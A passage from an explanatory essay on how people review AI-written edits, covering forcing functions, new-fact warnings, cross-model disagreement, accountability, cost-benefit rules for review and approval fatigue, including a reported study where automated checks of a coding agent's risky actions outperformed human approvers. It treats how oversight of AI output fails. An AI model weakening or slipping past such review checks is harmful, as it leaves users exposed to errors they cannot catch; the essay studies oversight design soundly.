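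Students who accepted flawed suggestions often gave vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice" in response to a theory the AI system had made up, without considering the specific case. Some repeated the AI system's claim that its change would improve the flow.

Students who correctly rejected the made-up theory had not always noticed that it was made up. Twenty-four rejected it because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Those 18 might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their side. Only 14 students mentioned that the theory or its references might be false, including one who wrote that the journal's name "sounds fabricated".

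Students did better with the illogical interpretation, and 22 identified the flaw. They could find that error by reading carefully, whereas they would usually have to look up a false reference or recognise it from earlier study. Written reasons therefore probably help most when the reviewer already knows enough to judge the edit.

A lawyer asked to explain the shortened payment clause could type "clearer wording" and move on. A specific question, such as "Why does the buyer no longer need an invoice?", would be much harder to answer without thinking. The researchers similarly suggest telling users what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. But software can ask about the invoice only if it has detected that the edit removed that condition.

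It is also unclear why writing reasons helped. It takes time, which students may have spent rereading the suggestions. Being asked for a reason may have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, although if they had only become more suspicious, they would probably have rejected more of the sound ones too.

However, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people had to justify some of their judgments, chosen at random, and found that this made people less confident in their judgments but no more accurate. The results may differ because these participants were forming their own judgments, while the students had a ready-made answer they could accept without thinking. If so, writing a reason helps by making people stop and think before they accept an answer, and it may do little for someone who is already working through the problem.

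### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Requiring a written reason is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgment as someone makes it. Clinicians have used such steps for years, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such changes with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

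Some participants saw the system's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others, in the forcing designs, had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. A comparison group had no AI help.

When the AI system was wrong, people who saw its suggestion straight away chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they chose the same wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People with no AI help chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

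Across all the questions, including those where the AI system was right, people did no better with the forcing designs than when they saw the suggestion immediately. They did better with either than with no AI help. Slowing people down is therefore worthwhile mainly for documents in which following one bad suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a few good ones.

The experiment found no clear difference between the three forcing designs, but deciding first looks the most practical for document edits. Before opening the edited clause, the lawyer could write "45 becomes 30, nothing else", which takes a few seconds and makes the struck-out invoice condition look out of place. A 30-second wait before each of 40 edits would add 20 minutes, and the lawyer could spend that time reading email instead of thinking about the edits.

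Deciding what an edit should say before seeing the AI's version works less well for open-ended requests. Someone who asks for a clearer introduction cannot predict the new wording, though they could list the facts it has to keep. The teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's judgment, but no one has tested requiring people to do this when they review AI edits to a contract.

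Users may not welcome these changes. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a vendor that chooses its review screen by asking users which one they prefer could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through.

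Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a short questionnaire about how much people enjoy effortful thinking. On questions where the AI system was wrong, those who enjoyed it went from choosing the best replacement 2% of the time to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove, so the forcing designs also helped people who dislike effortful thinking.

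### Warning about new facts

People who have to think hard about every edit use much of their attention on harmless ones. The review step can instead mark the edits most likely to need checking.

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor that warns users when an AI edit adds information that was not in the document. The language model that writes each edit also labels whether it contains new information, which is easier than judging whether the information is true. The researchers labelled 200 edits by hand without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 97.5% of the edits.

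A user who sees the warning can accept the edit, dismiss it or click Verify, which produces a list of web searches. InkSync records each accepted edit. An audit screen can later highlight all the AI-written text still in the document so that the user or a colleague can check it.

The researchers tested this with 35 people who customised a travel agency's emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. They secretly instructed the AI system to put subtle errors in about half of its suggestions. Participants kept 43.5% of the wrong edits out of their emails when they had the warnings and searches, compared with 23.4% when they didn't.

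When another participant audited emails that writers had edited with the warnings on, the writers kept out or the auditors found 73% of the wrong edits, a much larger share than the writers kept out alone. This implies that the auditors found roughly half of the wrong edits the writers had let through, if the audited emails were typical.

This result is more encouraging than the one for Skitka's two-person flight crews, probably because the auditors had a separate job, with five minutes, a list of marked passages and no other tasks. A company that wants a second reviewer should probably give that person specific passages to check instead of the whole contract.

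A check with InkSync took 44 seconds on average. Participants started only about two checks per email, although the AI system had suggested about three wrong edits and three right ones, so many suggestions went unchecked even with a warning attached. The unaided task seems to have come first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Participants would also have had good reason to be wary of a system that was wrong half the time.

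InkSync's warning would not appear for the payment clause, because removing the invoice condition adds no new information. A contract editor would need a warning for edits that remove a condition, an exception or a number. The software could then ask for a written reason only when an edit triggers a warning. That would take the reviewer far less time than filling in forty text boxes, but it would work only if the warnings flagged the right edits.

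### Marking where AI systems disagree

Comparing the output of several AI systems can also provide a warning. If they all produce the same words, those words are probably right, but if they differ, at least one has made a mistake or a different choice.

Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, tried this on medical speech. They ran eight speech-recognition systems on 50 recordings of medical talks, a little over eight hours in all, and lined up the transcripts word by word. Seven or eight systems agreed in most positions.

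When every word on which six or fewer agreed was marked, the marks covered 28.6% of the words and 93.7% of the errors. An error was about 37 times as likely at a marked word as at an unmarked one. If this held for consultations, a clinician could check less than a third of the transcript and still see nearly all the errors.

The study did not involve any reviewers, so it did not test whether people who see the errors would catch them. The researchers picked the cut-off after seeing the results, and one biomedical engineer decided which words were wrong. The recordings were prepared talks by a single speaker, which are easier to follow than a doctor and a patient interrupting each other.

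The 6.3% of errors without a mark are a bigger concern than such a small share would usually be, because they include mistakes that most or all of the systems made, and people may trust unmarked words too much, as stronger writers did with Word's grammar checker.

Marking where AI systems disagree would be harder for edits than for transcripts. A speaker usually said one particular word, but two good AI systems can write "within 30 days of acceptance" and "30 days after acceptance" without either being wrong. A word-by-word comparison would mark much of the document, and software that compares meanings can make its own mistakes.

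Comparing edits from two systems still seems worth testing for narrow requests. If one system keeps the invoice condition and the other drops it, a reviewer should see that difference. Running a second system costs money but takes none of the reviewer's time until the two disagree.

### Labels and warnings that AI can be wrong

The simplest thing to tell a reviewer is that an AI system wrote the text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how much people edit. Researchers with relevant expertise revised abstracts for a hypothetical conference, with incentives to make them good enough for reviewers to accept. People had written some of the abstracts and AI had written the rest, and the experimenters told only some participants which kind they had.

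Without labels showing whether a human or AI wrote each abstract, participants edited the human-written ones more, often because the AI-generated ones seemed easier to read. With labels, they edited both by similar amounts, mainly because they made fewer changes to abstracts they knew a human had written. Knowing that an abstract came from AI made little difference to how much they edited it.

The experiment measured how much people edited, and most of the changes it analysed were about style, so it can't show whether a label helps anyone find a mistake. A label could still mark the passages a reviewer should compare with a source, as InkSync's audit screen does, but it is unlikely to make people edit AI text much more thoroughly.

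General warnings have a similar weakness. In *Think Before You Accept*, the note about mistakes clearly wasn't enough, although the experiment cannot show how much it helped because every group received it.

Reviewers may check an AI's recommendations more if they first learn about the errors it could make. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people who used a dashboard with AI recommendations to choose between job applicants. Those who learned about possible errors in the system checked its recommendations more than those who received only general information. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this correlation doesn't show that checking caused the better choices.

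For document editing, a warning such as "This assistant sometimes removes conditions when it shortens a clause" would be more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because reviewers would know what to look for. The warning would need updating as models change, since an outdated one could lead reviewers to look for the wrong errors.

### Does accountability help?

Kupfer and colleagues reminded another group that they were responsible for the decision. Unexpectedly, these people did not check more than the group given general information. This suggests that a sentence such as "You are responsible for reviewing this content" may not make a product's users check more.

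Mosier and colleagues had a similar result with professional pilots in a simulator. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel accountable.

Other experiments found a benefit. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a flight simulator study that varied what people were accountable for. Kupfer and colleagues summarise the study as showing that automation bias fell among people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, says the study found fewer errors of omission and commission.

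*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80%, but this difference did not appear among students who were accountable for their work.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because "accountable" covers several different arrangements. Reminding reviewers that they are responsible doesn't give them anything different to do. Reviewers have a reason to check each decision if they expect questions about its accuracy, but they also have a reason to hurry if their manager counts completed reviews. A law firm that wants careful review should therefore avoid judging its lawyers mainly by how many contracts they finish.

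Accountability can also make judgment worse. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) sets out a framework for predicting when it does so, when it reduces bias and when it has no effect. Lerner and Tetlock's earlier review, as summarised by Wilkins, found that accountability usually helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, but don't know to whom. One reason may be that someone who knows what the boss wants to hear can prepare that answer instead of thinking about the question.

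Requiring a signature is poorly timed because an officer signs a Draft One report after finishing it, when checking it properly would mean starting again. Officers who sign reports every week know the declaration is coming, which could make them read more carefully from the start, but it doesn't direct them to check any particular fact. Officers come across the absurd sentences planted in some drafts before they sign, but they can find these by skimming.

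It would probably help to tell reviewers before they start that someone will later pick a few of the edits they accepted and ask why. That person doesn't need to be present during the review. In an experiment by Wilkins, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Those who expected an interview afterwards differed from the others in how many resources they shared and how well they scored, though the game did not involve reviewing anything.

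Spot checks could also discourage reasons like "it's reasonable". The students who wrote those were anonymous and ungraded, so a poor reason had no consequences for them. A reviewer whose supervisor might read the reason could face consequences for a poor one, although they might also learn to write reasons that please the supervisor. The supervisor could read five reasons a week, without telling the reviewer in advance which five, and ask about one of them. This would take a few minutes.

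## Which edits need a person's approval

Written reasons, warnings and spot checks all take a reviewer's time, and many AI edits are too minor to justify it. Lawyers filing briefs and clinicians signing notes have to check the text however long it takes. Everyone else can weigh the time needed to review an edit against the loss that the review is likely to prevent.

### When a review pays for itself

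As before, p is the chance that an edit is wrong and c is the catch rate. Let L be the loss if a wrong edit stands and r the cost of looking. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, it falls to p(1 − c)L, but the reviewer's time costs r. Review is the cheaper option when p(1 − c)L + r is less than pL, which simplifies to

p × c × L > r

Suppose 2% of edits are wrong, the reviewer catches 40% of those, and each review costs $0.50. Each review then prevents an expected loss of $4 if a wrong edit would cost $500, but only 8 cents if it would cost $10. Review saves money only when a wrong edit would cost more than $62.50.

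Factories have used a similar rule for decades. Baudin (2017) describes the version that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. This is the same rule with a catch rate of 100%. In the example above, it would lower the break-even loss from $62.50 to $25, so a company that assumes its reviewers catch everything will order too many reviews.

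L has to be an average over all wrong edits, including the rare disasters. If 99 wrong edits in 100 cost $5 to fix and the other costs $50,000, the average is about $505, and review is worth its cost even though nearly every mistake is trivial. People who judge by the mistakes they have seen tend to set L too low.

Undo lowers L, but only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrong edit costs $500 if nobody notices it and $1 to undo if somebody does. With a 90% chance of someone noticing, L is about $51, and review costs slightly more than it saves. With a 50% chance, L is about $250, and review saves more than it costs. The shortened payment clause is closer to the second case because its mistake is easy to miss.

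Sending or signing the document raises L again, because undo can't change the other party's copy. So an edit that isn't worth reviewing in a private draft of a contract can be worth reviewing once the contract is sent or signed.

Reviewers also reject some good edits, which raises r. If they wrongly reject 15% of good edits and each one takes $4 of work to redo, r rises from $0.50 to about $1.09 and the break-even loss rises to about $136. The students in *Think Before You Accept* rejected between 14% and 19% of sound suggestions, so that rate is realistic for some people. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for checking figures that software has read from invoices and bank statements. Lonkar also recommends measuring how often reviewers change correct output as well as how often they accept errors.

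### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule compares review with no review, but it doesn't show whether the edit is worth making. In the $500 example, the reviewer still misses 60% of the wrong edits, which leaves an expected loss of $6, and the review costs another 50 cents. Unless a correct edit is worth more than about $6.60 to the user, leaving the text alone is better.

This three-way choice is the one that Horvitz analysed for LookOut, his email scheduling program. He wrote the expected value of acting without asking as

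P(G|E) u(A,G) + [1 − P(G|E)] u(A,¬G)

where P(G|E) is the probability that the user has the goal G, given the evidence E in the email, and u is the value of taking the action A when the user does or doesn't have that goal. Asking the user and doing nothing have similar formulas. On a graph with the probability along the bottom, each option is a straight line, and the best option at any point is whichever line is highest.

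Acting gives the best result when the program is right and the worst when it is wrong. Asking gives a less extreme result in either case. There are therefore usually two thresholds for how likely the program is to be right. Below the lower one it should do nothing, above the higher one it should act, and between them it should ask.

For an AI edit, the relevant probability is the chance that the edit is right. With the earlier numbers, and assuming a correct edit is worth $5, software should apply the edit without asking if the chance of an error is below 0.25%, ask if it is between 0.25% and about 1.5%, and leave the text unchanged if it is above that.

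The middle range shrinks as the cost of a look rises, and in this example it disappears at about $2. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about people deciding whether to ignore, verify or trust AI-written research. If verifying costs too much, one of the other two choices is always at least as good.

Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. Horvitz noted that an unwanted offer of help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and LookOut waited longer before interrupting someone with a long email to read. An editor could similarly wait to ask until the user stops typing. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves, which would suit a lawyer who works on both internal memos and contracts.

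The difficult part is estimating how likely each edit is to contain an error. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested whether an AI system's stated confidence could provide that estimate. Four models performed six kinds of document work from financial services, and Ahuja calculated how much of their output a person would still have to check to keep errors to about 1%. When the system gave no confidence, a reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all of it. When the system cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer had to check only 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

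That is a large saving, but it depends on the task. On summaries of long documents, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 where 0.5 is chance. The kind of task was a better guide to accuracy. Models copied fixed fields out of fund documents without error, but got only about 80% of answers right when they had to reconcile a balance with a list of transactions. The documents for both tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones.

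### What it costs to look

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece of AI work, at a cost of $86. At that rate, 50 cents pays for about 38 seconds of an expert's time, which is enough to compare two versions of a payment clause but not to find out why the invoice condition was there. If an edit has a 10% chance of containing an error and the reviewer catches 40% of errors, L would have to be above $2,150 to justify a full $86 review.

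Review time also limits how much a better model can help. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates from the GDPval figures that if experts review every output, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if it never made a mistake. The limit would be much the same for newer models if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each output.

Unused drafts also take up time. The New York health system in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* generated a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

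A saving of 24 seconds on each draft that staff used comes to less than five seconds per draft when spread over all the drafts they saw. If they spent even six seconds glancing at each draft they didn't use, that would have cancelled the saving. Staff also chose when to use a draft and may have chosen the easier messages, so the AI may not account for all 24 seconds.

These drafts date from 2023 and 2024, and better ones would get more use. But other early results were similar. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* found that 122 physicians at UC San Diego spent longer reading messages when they had AI drafts and no less time replying. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft clinical note.

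In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) estimated how much clinicians would have to change AI-drafted replies to patients. They tested the drafts on a few hundred messages. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete. The 146,000 conversations cited in news coverage were patients' messages with replies that clinicians had written themselves, and nearly all of them were used for training.

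The best models would have cut this editing by 25–26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wanted to say, but only 20% of the drafts' text matched anything in the clinicians' replies, so the clinicians would have to delete most of each draft.

Drafts by people also need heavy editing. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it cut the editing by only 24%. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the AI system. In the cost rule, changing a correct sentence to suit one's own taste raises r without preventing any loss.

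Some edits matter a great deal. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman on reflux medication who wrote about persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. One catch like that could justify the time a clinic spends reviewing many harmless drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues did not time anyone, so their percentages don't show how many minutes that takes.

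A reviewer also decides how long to look, and a longer look catches more. Lijo models this by assuming that the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In his example, κ is 5 minutes, an error costs 10 minutes to fix at review, and one that slips through costs 600 minutes later. Checking then pays only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the best checking time grows slowly, to about 4 minutes if 2% of drafts are wrong and 12 minutes if 10% are.

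In both cases, the reviewer who checks for the best length of time still leaves errors in 0.85% of the drafts. In this model, a more accurate AI system saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't lower the share of finished documents with errors until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

Trusting the AI system too much loses more time than it saves. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are wrong when the true figure is 10% saves about 12 minutes of review per draft, but the extra errors make the total time lost about 33 minutes higher. Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer in place of a person. The AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when it was told that the drafts were ten times as reliable as they were. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate. People may respond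 less sharply to a stated error rate.

### The case for fewer approvals

Each request for approval can also make the reviewer worse at handling the others. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for when software asks so often that users approve by reflex. Asking a reviewer to approve trivial edits can therefore lead them to miss a serious error.

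A contract might have 10 important edits, where a mistake costs $500, and 90 minor ones, where it costs $10. As before, 2% of the edits are wrong and each review costs 50 cents. A reviewer who sees only the important edits catches 40% of the errors in them. If adding the minor ones lowers that rate to 30% for all edits, the extra reviews cost $45 in time. They prevent about $5 of expected losses on the minor edits but add $10 on the important ones, which leaves the company about $50 worse off.

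The best evidence for this comes from programming. In August, Anthropic made automated checking the default in its coding tool for most subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had approved 97% of the tool's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of risky actions, while the automated check caught 89%. Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, and they caught only six of the 116 risky actions that the automated check missed.

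When software has already checked an edit, the cost rule should use that last number, because a second check is worth only what it adds. People caught 143 risky actions on their own, but would have caught only six more after the automated check. The loss at which it becomes worth asking a person would therefore be about 24 times as high. Real developers might do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the tool, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

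The result may not apply to prose. Developers can often test whether code works, and in Microsoft's experiment with repeated edits, AI systems damaged Python code much less than other documents.

Prose is harder to check because the same change can be right in one document and wrong in another. If the buyer gave up the invoice condition in a phone call with the supplier, deleting it is correct, but the software may have no record of the call. An automated check could still compare the edit with the request. If the user asked only for 30 days, a missing invoice condition is suspicious. If they asked for a simpler clause, the software has to guess which parts of the old meaning they wanted to keep. The AI systems in Ahuja's summaries could not detect their own errors in this kind of judgement.

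People reviewing edits to documents also have an advantage that the testers lacked. A lawyer who requested an edit, for example, knows what the contract is for. Biro's physicians caught about a third of the dangerous drafts, which is poor but more than twice the rate in Anthropic's experiment, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were very different. This is a reason to have a person approve changes in meaning, but not every punctuation change.

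### Ways to divide the work

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that AI agents always get approval for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, but generally not for reversible ones. This rule is easy to apply, but almost every edit to a document is reversible until somebody sends the document. An AI system could therefore rewrite a whole contract without approval and need it only to send the contract. That can work for a private draft if someone reviews the changes properly before it is sent. It works badly in a shared file, where colleagues may act on the new text long before then.

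Software can sort edits by their stakes, applying trivial ones, blocking forbidden ones and sending the rest to a person. A contract editor might apply spelling corrections, refuse to change the signature block, and ask about anything that changes an amount, a date, a party or a condition. In its January 2026 framework for AI agents, IMDA, a Singapore government agency, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

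An edit that the AI system labels a "grammar correction" can reverse a claim, so the software has to sort edits by what changed, not by their labels. If the categories are too broad, a person has to approve every edit to a payment clause, even the removal of an extra space.

Dividing edits by what software can verify is the most promising approach for narrow requests. When a user asks for 30 days instead of 45, an ordinary program can confirm that the number changed and every other word, comment and formatting property in the file stayed the same. The check costs almost nothing to run, and its accuracy doesn't decline with repetition. It would have blocked the shortened payment clause before anyone had to read it.

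When the request is to reword a clause, the program can at least confirm that the other 39 pages are unchanged, so the reviewer can spend all their time on one paragraph. It can't check whether the new paragraph means the same as the old one, or whether a clause elsewhere should also have changed. Asking the AI system to check its own work is a weaker substitute. In Ahuja's test, a second pass cut the share of output that needed human review from 49% to 44%, but it didn't make the work more accurate and nearly doubled the time the system took.

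Reviewing a document once before release takes less work than reviewing it many times along the way, because the reviewer can compare the final version with the last one a person approved. If the AI system has rewritten a clause five times, the reviewer reads one change instead of five. The reviewer also gets fewer requests for approval, so granting them is less likely to become routine.

On long jobs, reviewing an AI's work only at the end can be a mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise AI agents and repair their errors. Participants checked only at the end in one condition and also at intermediate points in the other. The researchers chose those points with a model that weighs time spent checking against time lost redoing work. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them.

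The agents in this research made many mistakes, and fewer checkpoints would be worth the interruption with more reliable agents. The researchers also measured time and preference, which don't show whether people missed fewer errors. But the reason checkpoints saved time still applies when one edit depends on another. If an AI system will build meeting slides from a corrected electricity total, a person should confirm the total first. Approving a plan is another quick early check, and users of Anthropic's tool were far more willing to reject a plan than a single action.

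A company could combine these approaches for its contracts roughly as follows.

| Edit | When the AI system makes it | Before the contract goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or formatting, with software confirming that no other wording changed | Apply it directly | Check a small sample |
| A narrow change, such as 45 days to 30, with software confirming that nothing else changed | Apply it as a tracked change | Search for related passages, such as the interest clause |
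| New wording in a clause with legal or financial effect | Show old and new wording to the person who asked | Compare with the last approved version |
| A change that others will act on at once, such as a price in a shared file | Get approval before others can see it | Have a second person check the marked passages |

Moving a kind of edit to a row with lighter review should require evidence, and gathering it takes more checking than most people would expect. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain one. Lonkar puts the number at about 2,995 for an error rate below one in a thousand, and higher if errors cluster.

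Both calculations assume that the examiner would find every error. If ordinary reviewers who catch 40% of errors find none in 352 drafts, the company can conclude only that fewer than about 2.1% are wrong. It would need to check this sample more slowly and carefully than its everyday work, and start counting again when the vendor replaces the model.
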